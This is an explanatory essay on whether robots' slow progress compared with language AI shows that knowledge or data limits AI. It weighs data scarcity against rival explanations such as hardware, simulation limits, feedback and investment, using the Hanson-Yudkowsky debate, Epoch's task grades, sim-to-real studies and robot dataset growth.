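# Does robotics' lag show that knowledge limits AI? Data scarcity and the rival explanations

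## What could slow robot progress show about a knowledge bottleneck?

Robots have improved much more slowly than the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that work with text, code and mathematics. *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, by the journalist Lee (2026), describes a year of very fast progress in programming, mathematics and cybersecurity. Progress on housework has been far slower. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), a report by Physical Intelligence, a company that builds models for controlling robots, opens by noting that language models can solve problems at the gold-medal level of the International Mathematical Olympiad but cannot write the answer down with a pencil.

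The pattern is older than language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers already did well at mathematics, chess and IQ tests, yet could not match a one-year-old child at perceiving the world and moving through it. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox: tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. Moravec's 1991 essay *The Universal Robot* estimated that an average computer of the time was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, but that emulating a whole brain would take about ten thousand Cray supercomputers. The cause of the paradox is still open. The usual explanation is that natural selection had far longer to tune grasping than algebra, but as Lambert (2023) points out in *Can robotics take off like GenAI?*, the paradox rests on observation, not theory.

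One possible explanation for slow robot progress is the *knowledge-bottleneck hypothesis*, the claim that what an AI system can do is limited more by the domain knowledge or data it has absorbed than by its general learning or reasoning ability. People have written a great deal about law, chemistry and programming, but almost nothing about how hard to press a sponge against a pan. If the hypothesis is right, a system that learns from their writing will be good at law and bad at scrubbing pans. The main rival view is that general learning ability carries over to new domains once the algorithms are good enough. If that is right, a capable learner should pick up housework fairly quickly, even though nobody has compiled the experience in advance, and robots' slow progress must have another cause.

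### Content against architecture

The dispute goes back to an argument between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, first in blog posts in 2008 and then in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. They argued about whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, and hardly mentioned robots. But the answer depended on what makes a mind capable. Hanson thought it was mostly "content", the many particular things a mind knows, while Yudkowsky put much more weight on "architecture", the general design that does the learning and thinking.

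Hanson's favorite example was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that could modify itself. It improved for a while and then stalled. Lenat concluded that the program had too little knowledge, and then built Cyc, a huge store of commonsense facts entered by hand. Yudkowsky replied that Cyc counted slightly against the theory, because Lenat had been adding knowledge for fifteen years and nothing dramatic had happened. Hanson answered that nobody had known how much knowledge would be enough. That answer is fair, but it shows how hard the theory is to refute, since its defenders can always ask for more knowledge.

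Yudkowsky's better objection was that Hanson's conclusion does not follow merely from showing that minds need content. It also requires a second premise: "There has to be no master trick to learning or producing content." Yudkowsky thought that such tricks exist, and named learning itself and the scientific method. Both men could agree that a competent kitchen robot must know a lot, but they would disagree about whether it can get that knowledge quickly, and this describes their dispute more usefully than the words "content" and "architecture" do. Open Philanthropy's (2016) notes of a conversation with Hanson give a careful version of the view he opposes, in which a few insights let an AI system learn very quickly how to improve in many areas. The finished system might be very complicated, but a small set of learning algorithms would have produced the complexity. Hanson has kept to the opposite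 view, and in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* he holds that the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general.

Yudkowsky's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), written six years after the live debate, presented AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. The DeepMind program had reached superhuman strength at the board game Go after three days of playing against itself, without using any human games. He wrote that centuries of accumulated Go knowledge had turned out to be dispensable. He conceded that Go is a closed system in which a program can practice against itself, and guessed that a defender of Hanson might fall back on the claim that the wider environment perhaps contains many facts that are very hard to learn, however fast the learner thinks. A kitchen looks like a good example of such an environment. AlphaGo Zero could generate as many games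 as it wanted from the rules alone, but nobody has a complete set of rules for how kitchen objects such as wet sponges behave.

Language models don't settle the matter, because each side can claim them as evidence. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes a passage in which Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge. Language models instead learned from raw text with a fairly simple and general design, which seems to fit Yudkowsky's view, though the huge amount of text they needed seems to fit Hanson's. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky said that an AI system could skip the slow schooling people go through and download what it needed from the internet. That is roughly what happened with written knowledge. Robots look like a better test because there was little to download for physical skill.

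### What a robot learns from

A modern robot runs a *policy*, a program (usually a neural network) that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. Many developers now start from a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text from the web, and extend it to output motions. The resulting *vision-language-action model* (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction such as "wipe the counter" and produces movements. According to the RAI Institute, a robotics laboratory, developers start from vision-language models because these can already recognize objects, understand spatial relationships and reason about what must be true before and after a task.

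Robot models, like language models, are trained in stages. *Pretraining* uses a large, mixed dataset, and *fine-tuning* then uses a smaller one for a particular task. For language, the pretraining data already existed. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder recounts how developers kept benefiting from scraping more web pages, because almost every new page contained something novel.

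Robots need *episodes*, which are recorded attempts at a task, with the sensor readings and the actions. An episode is a demonstration if a person performs or steers it. One way to record demonstrations is *teleoperation*, in which a person controls the robot remotely. Each teleoperated demonstration takes a robot, an operator and about as much time as the task itself. Lambert wrote that people can't really scrape such a dataset and have to build it instead.

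Online video and simulation are obvious shortcuts to more robot data, but both help less than one might hope. Online video shows people doing all kinds of chores, but Scientific American quotes the roboticist Ken Goldberg as saying that it doesn't reveal their detailed motions, and that going from two dimensions to three is very hard. Simulation has had some successes. Lee reports that the startup Figure collected what it called years' worth of simulated demonstrations in a few hours, and that its robot then walked in the real world without any adjustment. Lee adds that the method works less well for many other tasks.

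### The argument in steps

With these terms the case from robotics runs as follows.

1. Text is abundant. The largest AI models learn from tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*.
2. Action data is scarce. People write all the time, but they do not leave behind recordings of what their hands did.
3. AI that learns from text has raced ahead, and robots have not.
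4. No other difference between the two fields is large enough to explain the gap.
5. So knowledge is what limits AI.

Step 4 is the one that fails if the two fields also differ in some other way, and it is easy to leave unstated. Physical Intelligence, for instance, attributes Moravec's paradox to sparse data. On this account, people do not consciously understand their own physical skills, so programmers cannot write them down. Machines must learn the skills from data instead, and the web does not contain that data. This is plausible and explains why the lag is in physical skills, but it does not rule out other explanations for the same lag.

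Such a cause is a *confounder*: another cause that could produce the same lag, so the lag alone cannot show which one is at work. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* mentions one alongside the missing data. A language model can attempt a mathematics problem inside a computer, where a wrong answer does no damage, but a robot has to attempt its task in the world, where failure can be expensive or dangerous. For this reason, language AI would probably have moved faster even if both fields had started with equally large datasets.

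Step 5 also goes beyond the evidence, which concerns robots, to a claim about AI in general. A shortage that holds back pan-washing robots might have no counterpart in chemistry, for example.

### The rival explanations

*14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, September 2026) lists other possible reasons for slow progress, starting with the limits of robot hands. The human hand has roughly two dozen degrees of freedom (separate ways its joints can bend) and about 17,000 touch sensors. Some robot hands match it on a single attribute, and a few have as many as 27 degrees of freedom, but none combines its flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability. Some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a fingertip, but so far the sensors are not durable enough for heavy use.

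Newman then discusses control, which is hardest with floppy materials that shift suddenly; vision in cluttered scenes; planning, and replanning when a bolt sticks or a child runs into the kitchen; and context, such as where a household keeps its supplies. Newman includes the lack of ready-made training data as another of these difficulties. Newman also distrusts demo videos, the evidence most people see, because they may show the one success in a hundred attempts or use cuts to hide how slow the robot is. This makes even the size of the lag hard to judge from outside.

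The catalogue of abilities that a general-purpose robot needs is less damaging to the knowledge-bottleneck hypothesis than its length suggests. Some of the abilities may be missing because of a lack of data. A policy that grasps clumsily or loses track of objects on a cluttered shelf may have been trained on too few examples of those tasks. The weak fingertip sensors, by contrast, are a hardware problem.

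Other explanations concern the conditions under which people build robots. In *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics*, a discussion on the Open Robotics forum, the original poster argues that robotics lags because it has fewer researchers and because investors expect poor returns. One participant says a $2,000 laptop is enough for real software work, while a useful two-legged robot starts at perhaps $100,000. In *I changed my mind about world models*, Lorica (2026) says that engineers still have to assemble perception, grasping, motion planning and error recovery afresh for each application, and that a commercial robot must work quickly and reliably, which is harder than giving one good demonstration. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) imagine humanoids carrying coffee and clean sheets around a care home in 2036, and argue that this will remain fiction without progress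 on safety.

### Causes that compete with data scarcity, and causes that produce it

Some of these explanations compete with data scarcity, but others slow robotics by making data scarce, so not all of them count against the hypothesis.

Hardware can limit what a robot does, even when knowledge does not. Physical Intelligence tested its VLA, π0.6, on a set of household challenges that Benjie Holson had proposed as a "Robot Olympics". The company did not attempt one challenge, turning a dress shirt right side out and hanging it up, because the robot's gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve. More demonstrations would not have solved that problem.

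The price of robots usually limits performance by limiting data. If robots are expensive, laboratories buy few of them and record few episodes, so the policy is weak because it was trained on too little data. In that case, hardware is a cause of the poor performance, and the knowledge-bottleneck hypothesis is also true. Most of the rival explanations can work either through missing data or independently of it.

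| Rival explanation | How it could slow robots even with plenty of data | How it could make data scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The hand cannot reach, feel or press as the task requires | Robots cost a lot and break, so few of them record episodes |
| Differences between robot bodies | Engineers must adapt the controls to each machine | Episodes from one robot may be of little use to another |
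| Slow testing | Developers can try out fewer ideas | Each attempt takes real time and someone to reset the scene |
| Safety demands | A robot that usually succeeds is still not fit for release | Robots stay out of homes, where the varied episodes would come from |
| Smaller investment | Fewer researchers work on smaller models | Laboratories have fewer robots and operators |
| Learning methods that need too much data | A better method would get more from the same episodes | The supply is small only relative to what the method needs |

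The last row is awkward because it comes close to the general-learning view. "Too little data" always means too little for some particular learner. If a better algorithm could learn to wash pans from ten episodes, calling the current problem a shortage of knowledge would be accurate but a bit misleading.

### How far the lag can move the odds

Bayes' rule makes the effect of confounders exact. Let $K$ be the knowledge-bottleneck hypothesis, $G$ the general-learning view, and $E$ the evidence, here the fact that robots lag. In odds form the rule is

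$$\frac{P(K \mid E)}{P(G \mid E)} = \frac{P(K)}{P(G)} \times \frac{P(E \mid K)}{P(E \mid G)}$$

Evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses only to the extent that it is more likely under one than the other.

A likely competing cause can make the lag almost uninformative about whether $K$ or $G$ is true, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose $K$ and $G$ start at even odds and that, without a competing cause, robots would lag with probability 0.9 if $K$ were true and 0.2 if $G$ were true. Observing the lag then multiplies the odds of $K$ by 4.5, raising its probability from 50% to about 82%. Now suppose there is an 80% chance that a competing cause, such as bad hands, would have made robots lag in any case. The probability of a lag becomes 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98 under $K$ and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84 under $G$. The ratio falls to about 1.17, so observing the lag raises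 the probability of $K$ only to about 54%.

Comparisons that change one cause and hold the others fixed give better evidence. For its Robot Olympics, Physical Intelligence took π0.6, a model pretrained on a large and varied body of robot data, and fine-tuned it on new episodes for each task, usually less than nine hours of them. The resulting policies succeeded 52% of the time on average. The company also fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model without that robot pretraining, and it did not succeed at any task. Neither model had a better gripper, so gripper design can hardly explain the difference. Earlier robot experience made a large difference, at least for these tasks.

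This supports the importance of data much more strongly than robots' lag alone does. But it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection, because the comparison shows only what today's learning methods can do with and without a lot of robot experience. A better method might have needed only the nine hours.

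## Which robot skills lag, and why do robots walk better than they handle objects?

Robots are much further behind at some tasks than at others. In *Where Autonomy Works*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) graded the best robot they could find on each of fourteen tasks as of February 2026. They counted only robots that perceive, decide and act without a person in control, which excludes most factory robots because they repeat scripted motions.

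| Grade | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Robots do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled settings | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
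| Pilot deployment | Robots do the task in the real world, within a limited area or scope | Transporting a person inside a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially, at the safety and quality the field expects | Picking items in a warehouse; maneuvering underwater |

All three tasks that mainly involve moving around had reached at least the pilot stage, compared with only one of the eleven handling tasks, warehouse picking.

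Robotic picking works in warehouses partly because a company can arrange the whole environment to suit the robot. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems succeed more than 99% of the time. In an uncut hour-long video, one of Figure's humanoids sorted packages at about a quarter of a worker's speed, with a claimed accuracy of 95%. Cables are harder for robots to handle. One robot plugged in four types of rigid connector without a failure, taking 27 seconds for each, but no robot has attempted to fully wire a PC inside its cramped case. The closest any robot has come to assembling furniture is positioning planks while a person drives all the screws.

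Robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people. Rivière and Denain consider this less serious than it sounds, since a robot can work 20 hours a day, or fold laundry while its owner is out. They found that the main obstacle is transfer, or coping with new objects, places and tasks without extensive retraining. Most demonstrations show a robot fine-tuned for one task in one setting. Laundry and tidying are partial exceptions. Physical Intelligence's π0.6, for example, could fold 50 unfamiliar items in a new home.

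The most visible change since February is in towel folding. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that a robot from the French startup Gobano Robotics worked an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry with a 99.5% success rate. Its throughput was 68% of a human worker's, so it was far less than 3 times slower. But Epoch's report already covered DYNA Robotics, whose robots had folded over 200,000 towels for commercial clients, and still rated laundry "validated in lab" because no company had deployed a robot for the full range of everyday clothes. That grade probably still holds, since *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (The Conversation, 2026) noted in October that no robot reliably handles the whole process from laundry basket to ironing.

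### Does the lag depend on which tasks people count?

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that there is a general pattern here to explain. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* he points out that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A proper test would take a sample of tasks and plot how hard each is for people against how hard it is for machines, but choosing the sample is difficult. Many tasks are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, and programmers solve them routinely. Many others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts, and these get little attention because there is little progress to report. Researchers mostly discuss tasks that are hard for one and easy for the other. Those tasks alone will show a negative correlation between human and machine difficulty, even if the full set would not.

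Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation, which holds that skills with a longer evolutionary history are harder to engineer. Reasoning may be recent, but it may also depend on everything animal brains learned to do before it, in which case abstract reasoning is not a separate, easy skill. The order in which robots have acquired skills also fits the explanation poorly. Animals walked on legs for hundreds of millions of years before any of them folded cloth, so walking should have been harder to engineer than folding laundry, but robots walked well first.

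This is a good objection to treating the paradox as a general law, and to any single score for robots. Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, cites a Stanford AI Index finding that robots fail at roughly 88% of household tasks. That figure depends heavily on which tasks were included. Epoch's list is also selective, because Rivière and Denain chose tasks partly for their economic relevance, and only where there were enough demonstrations or deployments to judge, which leaves out jobs that nobody has tried.

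Particular comparisons still hold despite the objection. Many adults can cook pasta and connect the cables in a PC, but no general-purpose robot had done either by February 2026, and adding tic-tac-toe to the sample would not change that. The objection does undermine any precise statement of how far robots trail language models, because there is no common list of tasks on which to compare them. Comparing robots' legs with their hands avoids this problem because the comparison doesn't involve mathematics or programming.

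Narayanan cautions about forecasts because computer vision was a standard example of Moravec's paradox until deep learning on graphics processors (GPUs) sharply improved object recognition around 2012. The main scientific ideas dated from the 1980s. A skill that engineers have failed to automate for decades may therefore be missing only one ingredient, which need not be knowledge.

### How a robot learns to walk in simulation

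Robots have caught up most in moving around, which was half of Moravec's original example. The Conversation reports that the humanoid Tiangong Ultra ran 100 meters in 8.64 seconds at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58 seconds.

Legged robots now usually learn to walk in simulation. *Real-World Humanoid Locomotion with Reinforcement Learning* (Radosavovic, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) describes the method in detail for Digit, a 45-kilogram humanoid about 1.6 meters tall.

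1. They built a simulated Digit. The simulator could not represent the closed linkages in the robot's legs, so they replaced the connecting rods with very stiff virtual springs.
2. They ran thousands of simulated environments at once on four GPUs and varied the physics between them: the robot's own dynamics, its control settings, the terrain, and the noise and delay in its sensor readings. Roboticists call this *domain randomization*.
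3. They trained a "teacher" policy by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favors those that earn a higher score. The teacher had access to the full state of the simulation, including physical quantities that the real robot cannot measure.
4. They trained a "student" policy that received only what Digit's own sensors would supply, together with its recent actions. It had no cameras.
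5. They ran the student in the manufacturer's more accurate simulator, without changing it, to weed out unsafe policies.
6. They installed it on the real robot with no further training.

In step 4 the student minimized a sum of two terms:

$$L(\pi_o) = L_{RL}(\pi_o) + \lambda\, D_{KL}(\pi_o \,\|\, \pi_s)$$

Here $\pi_o$ is the student and $\pi_s$ the teacher. The first term rewards the student for walking well, and the second penalizes it for choosing different actions from the teacher's. The weight $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, typically by the midpoint of training, so the student imitates the teacher at first but can end up outperforming it.

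Domain randomization makes up for much of what the simulator gets wrong. If a policy practices with only one value for friction, it may come to depend on that value. Let $\xi$ stand for one setting of the physics, drawn from a range $p(\xi)$ that the researchers choose, and let $J_\xi(\pi)$ be the average score of policy $\pi$ in that setting. Training then looks for the policy that does best across the whole range:

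$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[J_\xi(\pi)\right]$$

If the range is wide enough, the real sidewalk falls within it. In their survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) distinguish the *reality gap*, which is the difference between the simulated world and the real one, from the *performance gap*, or sim-to-real gap, which is the difference in how well one policy does in each, $|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$. Only the performance gap has to be small, and a robust policy can keep it small even if the simulator is rather inaccurate.

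Digit's policy had 1.4 million parameters, which is tiny compared with language models. It took in the last 16 time steps of sensor readings and actions, or about a third of a second at 50 time steps a second. Radosavovic and colleagues think this short memory lets the policy adapt to the ground, because the difference between what it commanded and what happened carries information about the terrain. In a week of full-day outdoor tests on plazas, sidewalks, running tracks and grass, they saw no falls. When a foot caught on a step, the robot lifted its leg higher and faster on the next attempts, although training had included no steps. A very strong pull could still make it fall.

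The method has since become much faster. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained walking policies for two humanoids in 15 minutes on a single GPU. The simulation randomized friction, mass and delay, and shoved the robots every few seconds. The score used to train the policies had fewer than ten components, such as matching the commanded speed and keeping the torso upright. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulation was also central to training drone controllers that beat human champions at racing.

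Digit's training resembles AlphaGo Zero's more than a language model's, because it used no recordings of people or robots walking and the policy generated its own experience from a set of rules. That favors Yudkowsky's view that a general learning method can generate the content a skill needs. It also counts against the knowledge-bottleneck hypothesis, if the hypothesis means that an AI system needs knowledge people have already accumulated. Walking fits well with a weaker version, that a system is limited by how much relevant experience it can get, because simulation supplies nearly unlimited practice.

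### Why simulated practice helps hands less

On the weaker reading, robots should be worse at skills that developers cannot simulate well, and handling objects is one of them. Real materials deform under pressure, friction changes with speed, and two surfaces can suddenly switch between sticking, slipping and separating. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that simulators simplify all this to keep the computation fast, for example by modeling contact at single points. A policy that learned to grasp in such a simulator may let real objects slip. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) adds that simulators mostly treat objects as rigid, so policies fail to learn how to use touch, which they need to turn an object within the hand.

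Walking involves contact too, so contact alone can't explain why robots walk better than they handle objects. Part of the reason is that handling requires more precision. Rivière and Denain observe that a robot can be ten centimeters off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Goldberg (2025) writes in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* that an error of less than a millimeter can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. Walking is also easier to simulate, because researchers can cover most of what matters by randomizing a few quantities, such as terrain and mass. Xue, Ben and colleagues (2025), in *VIRAL*, call this the sweet spot for simulation and say that nobody has found the equivalent for handling.

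Xue and colleagues think that engineers can simulate tasks like scooping rice or cutting garlic with enough work. But each case needs its own tuning, and a household contains an enormous number of cases, including the stiffness of every garment, the damping of every cardboard box and the friction of particular oil stains. They suspect that getting all of this right would take more work than recording real data. *RoboSimStudio* (2026) describes a tool for this kind of tuning. The user performs a task, compares the simulated motion with the real one, and adjusts the contact and material settings until the two look alike. The researchers built 18 simulations this way, some with cables, cloth or soft objects.

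Simulation does not always remove the need for knowledge. The rules of Go were short and complete, and a rough version of the physics was good enough for walking. But to simulate a shirt, someone has to find out how that shirt bends. For kitchen tasks, someone still has to supply much of the missing knowledge, but to the simulator instead of the policy.

### How far simulated handling has come

The gap is narrowing, at least for rigid objects. Xue and colleagues trained a humanoid, the Unitree G1, to walk between two tables, put one object down, pick up another and turn around. It learned entirely in simulation and succeeded in 54 of 59 consecutive real trials. This took more help than learning to walk does. The final stage of training ran on up to 64 GPUs, and the researchers recorded 200 demonstrations by teleoperating the simulated robot, which they used as starting points for practice.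 The demonstrations raised the teacher policy's success rate in simulation from less than 10% to nearly 95%.

Other results vary widely. In *FetchMan* (2026), a policy for walking to an object and grasping it, also trained without real data, reached 73.3% success on a real G1. Success on the combined task fell to zero when the researchers used a different image-processing network, so transfer can fail for reasons other than inaccurate contact. A policy for a fixed arm in *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) averaged 35% success after about 800 simulated demonstrations per task. *Zero-HLM* (2026) compared simulated and real demonstrations on three tasks that combine walking and handling. A hundred simulated demonstrations per task gave 43.3% success, slightly less than the 46.7% from a hundred real ones, but eight hundred simulated ones gave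 66.7%.

*MolmoB0T* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, is the most serious challenge to the view that handling needs real data. Ai2 used scripted motion planners to generate 1.7 million simulated demonstrations, varying the lighting, textures, friction and camera positions. The main policy trained on them, MolmoBot, successfully picked up and placed real objects in 79.2% of 120 trials. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, trained on more than 10,000 hours of real robot data, managed 39.2% on the same type of arm. MolmoBot had an advantage because it specialized in the kinds of task tested, but it still doubled the success rate of a strong policy.

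*MolmoB0T* credits the data. It reports that a policy with exactly the design of Physical Intelligence's earlier π0, trained only on the simulated demonstrations, did significantly better than π0 itself. But this policy scored 46.5%, far below the 79.2% of MolmoBot, which learned from the same simulated dataset. The choice of model evidently mattered a great deal too, so the result can't be treated as evidence about data alone.

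The simulated dataset also leaves out cases with more difficult physics, such as soft objects and more demanding contact, which the paper leaves to future work. It covers only rigid objects and jointed ones such as cabinets. In tests on real doors, a specialized version of the policy grasped the handle in 4 of 9 trials and opened the door in 2, though hardware faults interfered.

### How much the comparison proves

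Comparing walking with handling objects avoids some of the confounders in comparing robots with language models. A general lack of money or too much caution should have slowed progress on both skills. Researchers also often use the same robot for both, as with the G1, which ran Seo and colleagues' walking policies and Xue and colleagues' table-to-table policy. The comparison is still imperfect, because investors may favor one skill over the other and moving around has its own dangers, as self-driving cars show.

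Hardware is harder to rule out as an explanation, because handling objects also requires better hands and better touch than robots have. In the G1 trials, though, an expert with over 1,000 hours of practice controlled the same robot remotely and completed the task every time, taking 21.4 seconds per cycle compared with the policy's 20.2, so the hands were good enough for that job. They might not be good enough for a job that depends on feeling a fabric slip.

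Walking is also easier to score than handling objects. A simulator can immediately detect that a robot has fallen over, but it is much harder to write a score for a well-made bed. Xue and colleagues report that a score that gives too much guidance can trap the policy in a poor strategy or lead it to exploit flaws in the simulator, while one that gives too little may leave it unable to start learning. Engineers can find the right balance by hand for one task, but not for thousands. Narayanan similarly suggests that AI may have mastered chess sooner than law because nothing can check millions of legal arguments immediately and accurately. Poor feedback is a rival explanation to data scarcity, because even unlimited practice is of little use to a learner that cannot tell good attempts from bad ones.

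The comparison is also uneven because handling objects takes thousands of skills, while walking is close to being one. The difference looks modest when walking is compared with a single narrow task involving rigid objects, such as moving things between two tables. Much of the lag is in breadth, the transfer problem that Epoch identified. Simulation can help with breadth only as fast as people, or their software, can build practice tasks, and Xue and colleagues point out that nobody can build tasks they haven't thought of, such as dealing with a pet that gets in the way.

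## How large is the data shortage, and how much does more data help?

Since nobody can simulate every situation a household robot will meet, many developers record real ones. The best-known estimate of the data shortage is Goldberg's, published in August 2025. He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view all the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of teleoperated robot data reported by then came to about one year. At that rate of collection, he wrote, it would take 100,000 years to produce a robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT.

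The larger figure is easy to check. At 250 words a minute and three-quarters of a word per token, a person reads about 20,000 tokens an hour, or 175 million in a year of nonstop reading. A hundred thousand years of that is about 17.5 trillion tokens, which roughly agrees with the tens of trillions that Potter gives for today's largest models.

But the target depends heavily on the language model used for comparison. Potter puts the training text of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at about 300 billion tokens, or only about 1,700 years of reading. GPT-3 was useful for some kinds of writing, so robots might become useful long before their data reaches 100,000 years.

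### Why the gap need not take 100,000 years to close

Goldberg's calculation assumes that people will keep collecting data at the same speed, but collection soon sped up. Three months later, *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from the robotics startup Generalist, announced a robot model trained on 270,000 hours of recorded handling, or about 31 calendar years. Generalist was adding more than 10,000 hours a week, which is more than a calendar year (8,760 hours) and more than the largest dataset Goldberg had counted.

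Let $N$ be the target and $r$ the collection rate, in years of data per calendar year. At a constant rate the wait is $N/r$. Goldberg's $r$ was about 1, which gives 100,000 years. Generalist's 10,000 hours a week is an $r$ of about 59, which gives about 1,700 years. If the rate doubles every year instead, the wait $T$ becomes

$$T = \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{N \ln 2}{r}\right)$$

which is about 16 years from Goldberg's starting rate and about 10 from Generalist's. Nobody knows whether collection will keep doubling. Generalist described its operation as accelerating, but by April 2026, when Generalist released its next model, GEN-1, the total was just over 500,000 hours. That increase still works out at not much more than 10,000 hours a week.

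Goldberg expects general-purpose robots eventually, and his article is mostly about how to get data faster, so it would be unfair to treat the 100,000 years as his forecast. He proposes combining learned models with conventional engineering, so that robots become reliable enough for paid work and record data while they do it. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years of robot data in four years this way, while its machines sorted over 100 million packages.

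### Most of the new hours come from people

The datasets have grown mainly because developers started recording people instead of robots. Generalist said in April 2026 that it had trained the base versions of GEN-0 and GEN-1 without any robot data, using data from cheap devices that people wore during ordinary activities. Others use first-person video, usually from a head-mounted camera. *EgoScale* (2026) used 20,854 hours of it, more than 20 times as much as earlier efforts of its kind. In the same month, *DreamDojo* (2026) described its 44,000 hours as the largest video set yet for training a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change.

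Six months later, Dyna Robotics (2026) announced DYNA-2, trained on over a million hours of first-person video. The company describes this as 170 years of waking experience, which assumes a 16-hour day. Played continuously, the video would last about 114 years.

Datasets recorded on robots are still much smaller. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, from the newsletter topicqueue, reports that the Chinese retailer JD.com trained its model on over 53,000 hours of human video but only about 8,000 hours of robot demonstrations. Yicai Global's *China’s Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck* (2026) describes a Beijing facility with over 150 robots that had delivered nearly 30,000 hours of data to outside customers, though some of that may have come from the facility's hundred or so recording devices that have no robot body.

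| Reported | Dataset | Hours | Calendar years | Who or what did the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Largest teleoperated set in Goldberg's comparison | about 9,000 | 1 | Robots |
| November 2025 | GEN-0 (Generalist) | 270,000 | 31 | People |
| February 2026 | *EgoScale* | 20,854 | 2.4 | People |
| February 2026 | *DreamDojo* | 44,000 | 5 | People |
| April 2026 | GEN-1 (Generalist) | over 500,000 | 57 | People |
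| August 2026 | JD.com's model (topicqueue) | over 53,000, plus 8,000 | 6, plus 0.9 | People, plus robots |
| August 2026 | DYNA-2 (Dyna Robotics) | over 1,000,000 | 114 | People |

Goldberg was counting video paired with a robot's motion commands. By that definition, the gap has narrowed from about 100,000:1 to perhaps 30,000:1, if all the Beijing hours count. If recordings of people also count, the gap is about 900:1.

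Whether videos of people should count as robot training data is one of the main disagreements. Goldberg estimated that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video but considered it too imprecise to train robots on. DYNA-2's developers accepted the imprecision. According to topicqueue, they tracked hands in three dimensions and used wrist positions and signs of grasping as approximate action labels. The model also learned to predict future video, which needs no action labels. This doesn't solve the problem Goldberg described, but it may make a solution less necessary.

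### A year of reading and a year of motion

The ratio is also unreliable because its two sides use different units. How fast people read has nothing to do with how much a network can learn from the text. A person reads about 20,000 tokens an hour. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a later model that produces 100 motion commands a second, or 360,000 an hour, not counting the video. Robotics may already have more data than text when measured in bytes. Generalist handled dozens of petabytes for GEN-0, while 17.5 trillion tokens of text, at about four bytes each, would fit in 70 terabytes.

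Most of those bytes are repetitive, though. Each video frame is almost identical to the one before it, and a sorting robot's ten-thousandth parcel adds less new information than its tenth. Ambi's 22 years of data is much larger than the one-year set in Goldberg's comparison, but it would be a poor basis for a laundry robot because the machines handled only packages. Goldberg makes a similar point about factories, where welding and painting robots work around the clock but hardly vary what they do.

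A better comparison would measure how much new information each hour gives a particular learner, though nobody has a good way to do this. The 100,000-to-1 ratio is good evidence that robot data was very scarce in 2025, but it is little help in estimating how much more data a useful robot needs.

### Does more data help predictably?

In language modeling, developers could justify collecting more text because they had *scaling laws*, fitted formulas that relate a model's error to the amount of data, the model's size or the computation used. GEN-0's developers reported one for robots:

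$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $D$ is the size of the pretraining set, counted in action trajectories (recorded stretches of motion). $L$ is the model's error in predicting the next action on a new task, after fine-tuning on a fixed amount of data for that task. The exponent $\alpha$ determines how steeply the error falls as $D$ grows. The constant $D_c$ is the dataset size at which the formula gives an error of 1.

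Doubling $D$ multiplies the error by $2^{-\alpha}$. With an illustrative $\alpha$ of 0.1, each doubling would cut the error by about 7%, and halving it would take about a thousand times as much data. The formula is useful for planning even when the exponent is small. Generalist uses it to estimate how much pretraining a customer's task needs and how much task-specific data the pretraining can replace.

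To fit the law, the company pretrained models on different amounts of data and then fine-tuned each on 16 groups of tasks at once. More pretraining reduced error on all 16 groups, as long as the model was large enough.

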